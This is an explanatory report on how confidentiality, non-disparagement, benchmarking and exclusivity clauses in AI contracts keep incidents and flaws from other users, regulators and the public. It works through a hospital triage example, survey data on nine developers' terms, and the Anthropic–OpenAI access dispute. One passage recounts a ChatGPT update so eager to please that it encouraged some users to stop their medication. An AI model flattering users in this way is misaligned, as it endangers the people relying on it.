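# Contract clauses that limit disclosure of safety-relevant information about AI systems

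## How the clauses work and whom they keep uninformed

Contracts for buying, testing, licensing or supplying artificial intelligence (AI) often include clauses that control who may learn about a system's failures, its test results and the terms of the deal. Most of these clauses come from ordinary software and data contracts, where they protect trade secrets, prices and security details. In an AI contract, the same wording can also keep secret an incident (an event in which the system caused harm, loss or a breach of policy) or a flaw (a condition or behaviour that could cause harm, whether or not it has). The companies that signed may then know about a danger while other users, outside researchers, regulators and the public do not.

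### The parties and the clauses

The developer builds the model or system and sets its terms. A reseller or integrator sells it on, often inside a larger product. The customer is the business, agency or person that uses the system under a contract. An evaluator tests the system from outside, under an access agreement with the developer, and a data supplier provides material for training. One company can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. The paper also lists public bodies, which both regulate AI and buy it.

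A hospital that buys an app may have a contract with the app's maker but none with the developer of the AI model the app uses. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes such a healthcare app and warns that poor communication between organisations lets a flaw in a model update spread to countless products. The app's maker may also have promised the developer to keep secret something that the maker's customers need to know. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises customers to settle in advance who is responsible when an upstream provider's terms conflict with their requirements.

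Five kinds of clause can limit what these parties tell others. The sample wordings are invented.

- A confidentiality clause is a promise not to reveal defined information, with listed exceptions. "Customer shall not disclose non-public information about the System to any third party."
- A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the other party or its product, even truthfully. "Neither party shall make statements that could damage the other's reputation."
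- A benchmarking restriction bars testing a product's performance, or publishing the results, without the seller's consent. "Customer shall not publish performance tests without Developer's written approval."
- A competing-use restriction bars using a service to build or improve a rival product. "Customer shall not use the System to develop a competing model."
- An exclusivity clause is a promise to deal with, or give access to, one party only. "Supplier shall make the Records available to Developer alone."

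The clause types overlap more than their definitions suggest. *Silent Updates* (2026) treats competing-use restrictions as a possible bar on benchmarking, since a developer could argue that a comparative test helps a rival. Non-disparagement clauses differ from confidentiality clauses because they depend on a statement's effect rather than the source of its information, so a customer could breach a non-disparagement clause by repeating a fact that newspapers had already published.

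### Inside a confidentiality clause

Common Paper's *Cloud Service Agreement*, a free template for selling cloud software with an optional AI addendum, has a typical confidentiality clause. It covers anything a party marks as confidential or the recipient should reasonably understand to be confidential. It also covers the existence of the agreement and, for the seller, "non-public information about the Product". It excludes information that the recipient already knew, that is public, that the recipient received from someone free to share it, or that the recipient developed independently.

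There is a decent argument that this definition does not cover a failure the customer saw for itself. The definition begins with information that one party disclosed to the other, and a doctor who notices a wrong answer on her own ward did not learn of it from the developer. The AI addendum also gives the customer ownership of the system's output. But the phrase "non-public information about the Product" is broad, and a serious account of a failure is likely to draw on the developer's documentation or its replies to support requests. Other contracts leave less room for this argument. The agreement in *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Co* (Supreme Court of Delaware, 2012), a dispute between two producers of construction stone, also covered analyses, studies and notes that the recipient wrote itself, if they reflected the other side's non-public information.

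AI gives the parties more to disagree about when they define confidential information. According to Vorys' *AI Licensing Tip*, customers may ask for all their inputs and outputs to count as their confidential information, while developers may claim the same protection for training data from outside suppliers.

The next part lists permitted recipients. Common Paper's cloud template allows disclosure to users, employees, advisers, contractors and representatives who need the information and have accepted equally strict duties. The customer is responsible for any breach by them. Other customers of the same developer are not on the list. The standard wording of Common Paper's *Mutual Non-Disclosure Agreement* also excludes sister companies unless the parties add them.

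In Common Paper's benchmark of non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), 74% set a fixed period of confidentiality, most often two years, and 26% last for ever. The cloud template's confidentiality clause continues after the contract ends and has no end date, so dropping a faulty product does not free a customer to discuss it.

The clause is enforced through injunctions and damages. Under Common Paper's cloud template, a party may seek an injunction against an actual or threatened breach without posting a bond, which is a deposit to compensate the other side if the injunction proves wrong. The template generally bars claims for lost profits, but not for breaches of confidentiality, and its pre-ticked options raise the cap on damages for those breaches. Another option, left unticked, removes the cap if the breach resulted from gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If the parties chose that option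 and a court counted a deliberate warning to outsiders as wilful misconduct, the customer's liability would be unlimited.

### Why "required by law" does not cover a voluntary report

The usual compelled-disclosure exception covers only what the law requires. oneNDA's *Mutual Non-Disclosure Agreement*, a plain-language template, lets a recipient share information "if required by law or regulation", with prompt notice to the other party where the law allows it. The general ban still applies to voluntary reports, which normally include submissions to an incident database and emails to a regulator from a customer with no duty to report.

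The clearest official reading of such wording comes from finance. J.P. Morgan Securities asked clients who received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 to sign a release that required them to keep everything about the account secret. They could still answer inquiries from government bodies and disclose what the law required. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), found that the release still impeded clients from reporting to it, because it did not let them contact the regulator on their own initiative. At least 362 clients had signed since 2020. The firm paid an $18 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and rewrote the release to tell clients that they may give information to any authority. The release applied to customers rather than employees, so the parallel with commercial AI contracts is fairly close. However, it was a breach only because a specific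 securities rule prohibits impeding such reports.

Some exceptions are narrower still. In the *Martin Marietta* case, one company used and published the other's secrets in a hostile takeover bid, then argued that the law required those disclosures once it had made the bid. The contract's exception referred to subpoenas, investigative demands and similar process. It required prompt notice, so that the other side could seek a protective order, and allowed release of only the portion that counsel considered legally required. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Co*, the court held that the contract permitted disclosure only after an outside demand and completion of the notice process. Benesch, another law firm, explains that the lower court had excluded legal duties that a company brings on itself by its own discretionary acts.

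Under wording like that, a customer with a statutory duty to report an incident could fall outside the contract's exception and would have to rely on the statute overriding the contract. Common Paper's phrase, "to the extent required by Applicable Laws", is safer for the customer because it applies even if no one has demanded the information.

### Secrecy in both directions

The developer may also promise confidentiality. UNCITRAL's *Notes on the Main Issues of Cloud Computing Contracts* (2019), guidance from the United Nations trade law commission, describes how a provider may forbid the customer to reveal the provider's security arrangements and other details of the service. The provider may in turn agree to keep the customer's data confidential, though some providers refuse and expressly waive any such duty.

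A developer that learns of one customer's incident may therefore be unable to tell the next customer what happened. Common Paper's cloud template protects non-public customer content and allows the seller to disclose usage data only in aggregate, without identifying the customer, but it lets the seller use feedback "freely without any restriction or obligation". Under those terms, if a hospital reported that a model misreads a certain symptom, the developer could probably warn everyone about the problem. It could not share the hospital's logs, and naming the hospital would be risky. If a contract treated every customer report as confidential, the developer might not be able to give even the general warning.

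Sometimes the developer does not find out that its system gave bad answers. Vorys notes that customers may bar the developer's staff from reading prompts or outputs except for security or legal compliance. This sensibly protects patient records, but it also removes one way for the developer to notice bad answers.

Contracts can also require disclosure. UNCITRAL describes clauses that oblige the parties to notify each other of security incidents and share audit results. But the signatories owe these duties only to each other, so a third party gains nothing unless one of them is free to pass the information on.

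### Four effects on disclosure

The simplest effect is prohibition, where the contract forbids the disclosure and no exception applies. Other clauses delay a lawful disclosure by requiring the customer to give notice first. Orrick's *CFPB States Supervisory Obligations Trump Nondisclosure Agreements* (2015) describes typical banking NDAs that require an institution to alert the other party before giving information to the institution's supervisor. The other party can use that time to negotiate or go to court. In the *Martin Marietta* case, the court's remedy was also a delay, a four-month halt to the takeover bid.

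When a clause requires the developer's consent to publish, as benchmarking restrictions commonly do, the decision rests with the party that has the most to lose from publication. The developer can also block publication by never replying to the request.

Deterrence through uncertainty is harder to observe, because its result is a report that nobody makes. *IBIB* (2026), a comparison of eleven commercial AI systems by employees of the software company Iterate.ai, shows some of this uncertainty. The team named the systems in its published results, but compiled a dated record of each provider's terms as a precaution. It found that several providers restricted benchmarking and noted that private order forms might override the public terms, so someone reading only the public terms could not be sure which rules applied. This uncertainty might deter a hospital with a small legal department from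 publishing, even though it did not deter Iterate.ai.

Even an unenforceable clause can deter people from disclosing information. *Clause preventing customer from speaking to regulators is void* recounts how a California appeal court refused in 2000 to enforce a settlement term that stopped an investor from discussing a selling agent's misconduct with regulators. That protection helps only customers who know about it or can pay a lawyer to find out. Evaluators can face pressure even without such a clause. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that assessors who depend on a developer for access to its next model may avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardize that access. This argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of how often assessors hold back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly restrictive access terms could also stop evaluators from following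 up unexpected findings, which would limit what they learn in the first place.

### A hospital and its triage tool

Suppose a hospital licenses an AI tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Staff notice that it has ranked several patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as routine. One of them was harmed while waiting. That patient's case is an incident, and the tool's tendency to miss sepsis is a flaw. The contract follows Common Paper's cloud template, changed to permit medical use because the standard version excludes patient health data and uses where a failure could cause injury. The contract has no safety carve-out, which is an exception that permits specified safety disclosures despite the confidentiality clause. The hospital removes patients' identities from anything it sends.

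The hospital may tell the developer about the problem, and should, since a warranty claim under the template requires enough detail to replicate it. The clause limits what the hospital can tell another hospital. "Our tool ranked these patients as routine" is the hospital's own observation and arguably falls outside the clause. "The developer told us that the last update caused it" is the developer's information, so the hospital needs consent to repeat it, even though this statement would help the other hospital more.

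Reporting to an incident database raises the same problem and leaves the hospital more exposed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that nine allow public disclosure but only three let the reporter stay anonymous. It also found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a hospital that tells only the developer cannot assume that anyone else will hear. If a law requires the hospital to report to a regulator, the exception applies once the hospital has notified the developer. Otherwise, reporting to the regulator puts the hospital in the same position as reporting to a database, unless another law protects voluntary reports.

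The other clauses change the answers. In the table, each row assumes that the contract contains only that clause.

| Clause | Developer | Another hospital | Incident database | Regulator | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality clause | Yes | Own observations arguable; developer's information only with consent | Own observations arguable; developer's information only with consent | Yes if the law requires it, after notice; a voluntary report is doubtful or needs consent | Own observations arguable; developer's information only with consent |
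| Non-disparagement clause | Yes | Doubtful, even if true | Doubtful, even if true | Doubtful unless the law requires the report or the clause exempts authorities | No, if the account is critical |
| Benchmarking restriction | Yes, though the test itself may need consent | Missed cases yes; test results only with consent | Missed cases yes; test results only with consent | Missed cases yes; test results with consent or if the law requires them | Missed cases yes; test results only with consent |
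| Competing-use restriction | Yes | Yes, but a comparison with a rival tool is doubtful | Yes, but a comparison with a rival tool is doubtful | Yes, but a voluntary comparison is doubtful | Yes, but a comparison with a rival tool is doubtful |
| Exclusivity clause | Yes | A warning yes; the records no | A report yes; the records no | A report yes; the records if the law requires them | An account yes; the records no |

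The benchmarking row depends on how the hospital learned of the problem. Noticing cases during ordinary care does not count as a test. If the hospital then runs a year of old records through the tool to count how many sepsis patients it misses, it has measured the product's performance and may need permission to publish the number. Running the same records through a rival's tool could also trigger the competing-use restriction. The exclusivity row applies if the hospital promised its triage records to this developer alone. The hospital may then speak freely about the problem, but it cannot give the records to a university team that wants to check the finding.

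Employees' agreements differ from commercial clauses mainly in whom they bind. An employee's agreement is often a one-way promise by an individual to an employer, whereas a commercial clause binds organisations and often restricts both parties. The nurse who first noticed the missed cases never signed the developer's contract, but the hospital is responsible for what its staff disclose, so it has a reason to restrain them. The securities rule in the J.P. Morgan case protects individuals in either setting. The SEC's enforcement director said the prohibition applies to "employment contracts, settlement agreements or elsewhere".

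## Why parties agree to secrecy and what it can cost others

A hospital that promises to keep a developer's information secret gets something in return, such as technical documents, a matching promise about its own data, or a better price. Defenders of confidentiality also argue, sometimes on safety grounds, that it protects people outside the deal.

### The case for confidentiality

Industry groups defend secrecy mainly as a way to protect trade secrets. In 2026 several of them objected to a draft US federal purchasing clause that would make AI contractors tell agencies more about their systems. TechNet's *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001, Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warned that documents on how a system makes decisions could reveal its architecture, and that describing test methods could expose evaluation techniques that companies treat as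 intellectual property. NetChoice's *Comments for the Record Cautioning the GSA Against Onerous AI Procurement Rules* also complained that companies would be forced to expose trade secrets. These groups represent companies that would have to disclose the information. But *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for much more outside scrutiny, also accepts that many safety details are legitimately confidential, and notes that developers already withhold some details that could help people misuse a system.

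Publishing an unpatched flaw can hurt the people the reporter wanted to protect. Longpre and colleagues want developers to share flaw reports more widely, but concede that a central collection of unfixed flaws could become a target for attackers. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system, adds that premature publication can alert malicious actors to what a model can do.

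Evaluators want to keep test questions secret because a model that has seen them in training will score too well. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) reports that when another team wrote new questions to mirror a well-known school mathematics test, accuracy fell by up to 13% in some model families. Running a test can also leak it, because an evaluator who uses the developer's interface sends the developer every question.

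The logs that would prove a failure may also contain customers' private data, such as a patient's history or a company's plans. *Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026), from BSA, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, says that many contractors cannot control what users type into fields that end up in operational records, and that one log may mix several customers' data. BSA made these points to argue against government ownership of such records, but they also give customers a reason to want the records kept private.

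Sellers say benchmarking restrictions protect against bad tests. According to FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003), they argue that a reviewer who must ask for consent will get the latest version and documentation, so the public will get an accurate review. This argument may be stronger for AI than for the boxed software of 2003, because developers change AI systems so often that a fair result can become misleading within weeks.

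The last argument for secrecy is that a customer may tell the developer more about a failure if it trusts the developer not to publish the account. BSA points out that feedback "rarely benefits only one customer", so a frank private report can lead to a fix for everyone. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, says that concern about exposing intellectual property can also cause under-reporting, and gives the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent.

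### Who pays for the silence

A contract can provide all of these benefits and still harm people who never signed it. *Illuminating Secrecy*, an economic analysis of confidential legal settlements, describes a debate over the same problem. Defenders see a mutually beneficial bargain in which one side pays for silence, while critics point to the third parties who never learn of a defective product. When a developer and a hospital negotiate, neither has much reason to consider the harm to other hospitals' patients.

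Companies would probably share too little safety information even without a confidentiality clause. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observes that an organisation that shares an incident bears the public-relations risk, while everyone who learns from it benefits. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) calls this a collective action problem, because a developer is even less willing to share if it cannot trust competitors to do the same. A confidentiality clause adds legal risk to sharing, which already has little commercial appeal.

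Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Secrecy and Safety*, built a formal model of how secret settlements can make products less safe. A firm sells a product, and the customers it harms complain and settle. Each of them knows only about her own injury, so only the firm can work out how safe the product is. The firm then decides whether to keep its technology or pay for a new one. It replaces the technology if the chance that a customer uses the product without harm is below this threshold:

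threshold = μ − t / (N × L)

Here μ is the average safety of a new technology, t is the cost of replacement, N is the number of customers, and L is the combined loss to the firm and the customer from each injury, including the cost of settling. Secrecy stops injured customers from comparing evidence, so fewer of them can prove their claims. With fewer settlements, L falls, and so does the threshold. In an invented example, μ is 90% and replacement costs 10 per customer. If secrecy cuts L from 125 to 100, the threshold falls from 82% to 80%, and the firm keeps some products it would otherwise have replaced.

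Customers in this model know that the firm settles in secret and may buy less as a result, so some firms would pay an auditor to prove their openness. Secrecy can still suit both the firm and its customers. If the product can also injure bystanders, Daughety and Reinganum think secrecy is unlikely to suit everyone, because bystanders tend to want the opposite of what the firm and its customers want. The firm and its customers may prefer secrecy when it makes claims much harder to prove, but bystanders probably do better under openness. When secrecy barely affects anyone's ability to prove a claim, bystanders can gain from it because wary customers buy less of the dangerous product, but the firm and its customers then prefer openness.

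The model is only an analogy for AI contracts. It covers settlements after an injury, assumes a single seller, and rules out contractual limits on liability, which are common in commercial software deals.

Many customers lack the bargaining power to refuse secrecy or demand an exception for safety information. BSA told the US government that contractors "generally have no contractual leverage" over the developers of language models. TechNet said resellers and integrators cannot change developers' standardised terms. Both groups were resisting new duties for contractors, so they had a reason to stress this weakness. Still, if federal contractors cannot change a developer's terms, a single hospital that buys through one of them probably cannot either.

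Secrecy also makes it harder to choose a safer supplier. A hospital that cannot see other hospitals' failures, or independent tests of rival tools, must rely heavily on sellers' claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this leads to adverse selection, in which careful developers pay for safety work while less careful ones make similar claims more cheaply. Evaluators have a similar problem with access agreements, which developers usually negotiate one at a time and rarely publish, so an evaluator may not know that another obtained better terms.

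### Fifty customers and one rare failure

A customer can learn little from a single wrong answer, since it might be a fluke or a user's mistake. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems that collect individual reports about one AI product, because many similar reports can reveal a fault that one report cannot. How soon anyone finds the fault depends on who can see the reports together.

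Suppose that a tool fails in a particular way once in 10,000 uses, that 50 customers each use it 2,000 times, and that three matching failures are enough to reveal a pattern. Each customer should expect 2,000 / 10,000 = 0.2 failures. The Poisson formula, which gives the probability of each possible count of rare, independent events, then gives the chance that one customer sees three or more:

1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2²/2) ≈ 0.00115, or about 0.1%

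The chance that at least one of the 50 customers sees three or more is 1 − (1 − 0.00115)^50, or about 6%. On average, 41 customers would see no failure, eight would see one, and one would see two. If they pooled their reports, they would have 100,000 uses and should expect ten failures:

1 − e^(−10) × (1 + 10 + 10²/2) ≈ 0.997, or about 99.7%

Pooling reports among only some customers also helps. Ten customers who shared reports would have about a 32% chance of reaching three, and 25 customers would have about an 88% chance.

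The calculation assumes that every customer has the same version and the same failure rate, that failures are independent, and that staff recognise and record each one. Real failures may cluster, so a hospital that treats many elderly patients might meet the fault more often and find the pattern alone. Staff also miss failures. If they caught and reported only one in ten, even the full pool would have only about an 8% chance of reaching three reports, so permission to speak would not be enough. Three matching reports could also be a coincidence, which is why analysts using the US vaccine reporting system look for reports that exceed a baseline rate.

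The developer may already have the pooled data, through support requests or its own logs, in which case the clause hides the pattern only from outsiders. But if a contract keeps the developer's staff from reading logs, as TechNet feared the draft federal clause might, the developer may not see the pattern either.

Outsiders depend heavily on developers choosing to disclose flaws. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish flaw reports or share them with competitors, even when rival models could have the same weakness. Incident databases fill only part of this gap because they rely on media coverage and miss unreported incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own data.

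People can pool reports quickly when they are free to talk. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT so eager to please that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users complained online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But Dai and colleagues caution that this fault affected almost everyone and that posts about it were popular. News of a triage error that eight hospitals have each seen once would be much less likely to spread that way.

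### Delay, private reporting and redaction

The parties can agree to terms between silence and immediate publication. Their contract could allow disclosure after a delay, allow private reports to a regulator, or let the customer publish once it has removed sensitive details. The table shows how these options apply to each reason for secrecy.

| Reason for secrecy | Delay | Private report to a regulator | Redaction |
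|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Little help, as a secret can stay valuable for years | Works if the regulator prevents leaks | Usually works, as an account of a failure rarely needs design details |
| Unpatched flaws | Works, with a deadline | Works if the channel is secure | Partly works, as a warning can omit the method of attack |
| Test questions | Works, but each round needs new questions | Works | Works, as evaluators can publish scores without questions |
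| Private data | Little help | Works where privacy law allows it | Usually works, though rare cases may stay identifiable |
| Misleading benchmarks | A short delay lets the developer point out errors | Little help, as buyers never see the result | Little help, as readers need more detail |
| Frank reporting | Little help if the reporter fears any publication | Works if the regulator does not punish reporters | Works if it hides who reported |

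Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to restrict what customers say than the industry submissions might suggest. The objections in those submissions are to handing over design documents and test methods, and a hospital that says "the tool ranked these sepsis patients as routine" reveals neither. Redaction is harder when the explanation for such an error is in the developer's own documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. But if the developer alone decides what to remove, it could remove the safety finding along with the trade secrets.

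When attackers could exploit a flaw, delaying disclosure serves the purpose of secrecy well, provided that the delay ends. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists the lack of reporting deadlines among the gaps in the US system. The case for delay is much weaker when the danger is an accident. A triage tool can miss sepsis without any attacker, and each week that other hospitals do not know about the flaw puts more patients at risk.

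Cruz and Aji show how temporary secrecy could work for tests. Organisers would seal the questions, developers would submit fixed versions of their models, and everyone would see the questions and scoring code after the event. But constantly changing the questions makes it hard to track progress over time, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out. Permanent secrecy creates other problems. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, warn that companies running private tests may have business ties to the developers they grade. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) objects that such tests leave all authority with whoever controls them. FrontierMath, a mathematics test whose makers could not at first reveal OpenAI's funding, raised similar concerns.

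Technology can also let outside organisations test a model and see the results while keeping their questions secret. Trask and colleagues ran a test inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Google supplied a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and outside organisations supplied private safety questions. Both sides could check which software the enclave was running before sending anything. The evaluators received overall scores, and neither side saw the other's material. The evaluators still had to trust that Google, which was also the cloud provider, would not collude with the chip makers. Even so, the pilot weakens the claim that protecting a model's internals requires restricting outside tests.

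Benchmarking restrictions, often called DeWitt clauses, are the hardest to justify on this comparison, because more information can correct a misleading test. *The DeWitt clause's censorship should be illegal* argues that others should be free to repeat a test and publish their results, and that existing law already covers deception. After its own ban came under scrutiny, the software company Network Associates used milder wording. It asked testers to check with the company that they had the current version, and warned that tests of old versions might mislead.

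The strongest argument for lasting confidentiality is that it encourages frank reporting, but only the recipient of a report needs to be bound by it. A developer can agree not to name a hospital that reports a problem without forbidding the hospital to speak about it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to European aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details, and avoid punishing people who report.

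A private channel also needs a trustworthy recipient. In 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found no clear place in the US government to send voluntary reports about AI capabilities, and said that companies feared leaks. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggests a neutral third party that would collect reports under a non-disclosure agreement and anonymise them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a dedicated information-sharing centre that could give trusted members more detail than others. Either body could pool information in the 50-customer example, as long as it was free to warn the other customers.

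Redacted reports must keep enough detail to be matched with one another. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that very fine categories can identify the people in a rare case, while very broad ones hide differences between incidents. A useful report about the triage tool would need the software version, the missed condition and the wrong ranking, but not the patient's exact age, the date or the name of the hospital.

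## What surveys of published terms show

### The DeWitt clause

Benchmarking restrictions were common in database licences decades before AI developers used them. In 1982 David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, worked with Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill on a standard set of tests for databases. They published results for several products, in which Oracle's database was very slow. In an interview for *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), DeWitt said that Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, called the department chair and demanded that the university fire DeWitt. The university did not, but "everybody soon inserted this clause saying you're not allowed to publish numbers". IBM was an exception, and still was in 2002.

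The test's role in prompting Oracle's clause is less certain. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) presents the clause as Oracle's response to DeWitt's research, while Dan Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired* reports this only as something people say.

By 2003, Microsoft, Oracle and Sybase all had licence clauses restricting the disclosure of benchmark results, according to *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003). Under the Microsoft licence quoted in Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause*, customers can test the database and use the results to decide what to buy, but they need Microsoft's written approval before disclosing benchmark results to a third party, including other buyers.

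Some newer database companies have left the clause out of their terms. Small Datum (2021), a blog about database performance, reports that checks between 2019 and 2021 found no such clause in the terms of MongoDB Atlas, CockroachDB, TimescaleDB and Altinity, though other new companies did use it.

### Nine AI developers

The most direct evidence on AI developers comes from *Silent Updates*, published in August 2026. Its main subject is whether outsiders can tell which version of a model a developer is running, but one of the 29 questions on its scorecard is whether the developer's terms permit benchmarking and publishing the results.

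The survey covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. All nine sell access to a model through a public programming interface (API), publish at least some safety documents, and plausibly fall under the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI. One person scored them from public documents and ordinary API access, recording the source, date and exact passage behind each score. The evidence contains more than 270 entries. A co-author then checked whether the passages justified the scores and whether similar passages were scored similarly. This kind of audit can catch a misquoted clause, but it is less good at showing how often two careful readers would disagree about a vague one, because the second reader has already seen the first reader's score.

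The survey scored six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere bans it explicitly. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict competing uses, which under the survey's interpretation could plausibly include benchmarking. Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 were not scored as restricting it, but their terms may not expressly permit it either, because the scoring rule marked developers down for a restriction and did not clearly require express permission. The result for Meta is also less certain than the others, since its API was in preview or behind a waiting list for part of the study.

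So the headline figure depends on whether the two kinds of clause should be counted together. There is a reasonable case for combining them, since a cautious university lawyer may not be willing to promise that a competing-use restriction allows a comparative test. But a hospital that counts the sepsis cases a tool missed is not building a rival model, and it would have a good answer if the developer complained. For independent safety testing, one in nine is the firm count and six in nine is closer to an upper limit. For a company that makes its own models, six in nine is more realistic.

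These restrictions matter more because, although seven of the nine developers surveyed publish numerical safety results, none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system they reach through the API is the one in the safety report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, calls the tested models "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match these names to the dated versions offered through the API. An outsider who doubts that the published results still apply would have to run new tests, which the contract may restrict.

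Developers that publish more do not necessarily allow more testing. Cohere earned the highest percentage on the scorecard, 62.9%, and has the bluntest ban. The six developers with restrictions averaged about 19 points out of a possible 37, compared with about 12 for the other three. Nine companies are too few to show why, but larger commercial developers may employ more people to write both safety reports and contracts.

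### What current terms prohibit

Cohere's terms go further than Microsoft's old database licence because they restrict testing as well as publication. *Silent Updates* quotes Cohere's *Terms of Use* (2022), which ban access for "monitoring availability, performance or functionality" and for any other benchmarking or competitive purpose. Read literally, this would stop a hospital from checking whether a triage tool built on Cohere's model still works. Cohere probably does not intend that, but the terms make no exception for a customer's own quality checks.

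Cohere's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025) applies the same ban to business customers, repeating the sentence, and adds a separate prohibition on benchmarking or competitive analysis. The version that Cohere (2026) updated on 22 July keeps the prohibition. It also applies to customers who buy Cohere's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Their terms, which Cohere (2025) updated in July, also forbid using the service to understand how to build a similar product.

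All three agreements also prohibit the customer from using the service in a manner or for a purpose that "adversely affects the reputation or goodwill of Cohere", or that harms Cohere's relationships with its customers. This restriction could affect safety reports. It resembles a non-disparagement clause, but it applies to how the customer uses the service and not directly to what the customer says. It probably does not cover describing a failure that occurred in ordinary use. Running a test to publish an unflattering result is harder to defend, because the purpose is then arguably to harm Cohere's reputation.

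The 2025 agreement is also lopsided. It lets Cohere use customers' data to improve and benchmark its own services but bars customers from benchmarking those services. Cohere can suspend a customer without first persuading a court if it believes in good faith that the customer has broken any provision.

A customer could negotiate a right to test, because under the 2022 terms the customer's subscription agreement takes priority where the two conflict. Cohere's *Usage Policy* also encourages responsible security and safety research and says that limited exceptions are possible, but those exceptions are to the usage policy, and the benchmarking ban is in a different document. A researcher would be wise to ask for written permission that covers both documents.

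Companies that host other developers' models can add their own restrictions. *Silent Updates* quotes terms from one such host, Together AI, that prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking". Together AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) were updated on 19 May. *Together AI Terms of Service*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, also lists benchmarking among the prohibited uses. According to ConductAtlas, Fireworks AI, another host, bans competitive benchmarking too. But ConductAtlas labels its Together AI summary as written by a model and not checked by a person, so the claim about Fireworks AI is weak evidence without the company's own wording.

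A host's ban can apply to models whose developers don't object to testing. If a model's weights are public, an evaluator with enough computing power can avoid the host by running the model on its own machines. But this would not show whether the host has changed the model, for example by compressing it to save money. *Silent Updates* found that Together AI was the only one of seven hosts to disclose such compression for individual models.

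### Terms that allow benchmarking on conditions

Other cloud companies permit benchmarking if the tester accepts the same treatment. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) quotes an Amazon Web Services (AWS) term under which a customer that tests AWS agrees that AWS may test the customer's products and publish the results, even if the customer's own terms forbid it. Small Datum also reports that Databricks replaced its ban with a reciprocal clause in 2021, just after publishing a test in which it did well and its rival Snowflake did less well.

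PlanetScale, a database host, has published a fuller version. Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking* announces that the company is replacing its DeWitt clause with permission to test and to publish the results, except for features still in beta. Testers must act in good faith, use a fair and transparent method, and describe the configuration, results and costs accurately. They must also disclose everything others would need to repeat the test, and let PlanetScale benchmark their own products.

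These conditions suit database companies that compare each other's speed, and some would transfer easily to AI. A hospital or university could readily agree to reciprocity, since it has no competing product for the seller to test. Full replication would be harder, because a hospital that tested a triage tool on old patient records could not publish them, and evaluators need to keep their safety questions secret. An AI version of the clause would need to let testers describe their method instead, or have a trusted third party inspect the test material. The parties could also dispute what counts as "good faith" or "fair", although a seller that wanted to block publication would at least have to explain what was wrong with the test.

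### When Anthropic cut off OpenAI

*Silent Updates* cites a 2025 dispute to show that developers can use competing-use restrictions against benchmarking. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API that July, and the news became public on 1 August. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic acted after discovering that OpenAI's engineers were using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to test GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty called this a direct violation of the company's terms.

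Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* reproduces part of a WIRED report that gave a broader account of how OpenAI had used Claude. According to WIRED, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing, and safety prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. The results helped OpenAI adjust its own models. OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, defended evaluating other companies' systems as standard in the industry and a way to improve safety.

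The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* summarises Anthropic's terms as prohibiting reverse engineering and the use of its models to develop competing products. Using Claude Code in work on GPT-5, one of the two activities these reports describe, comes close to developing a competing product. The other, giving both models the same questions about self-harm, is a comparison, and it becomes product development only if OpenAI then uses the answers to change its model. A developer that runs such a test will nearly always want to use the answers, so testing is hard to separate from product development when the tester is a rival, and much easier when it is a university.

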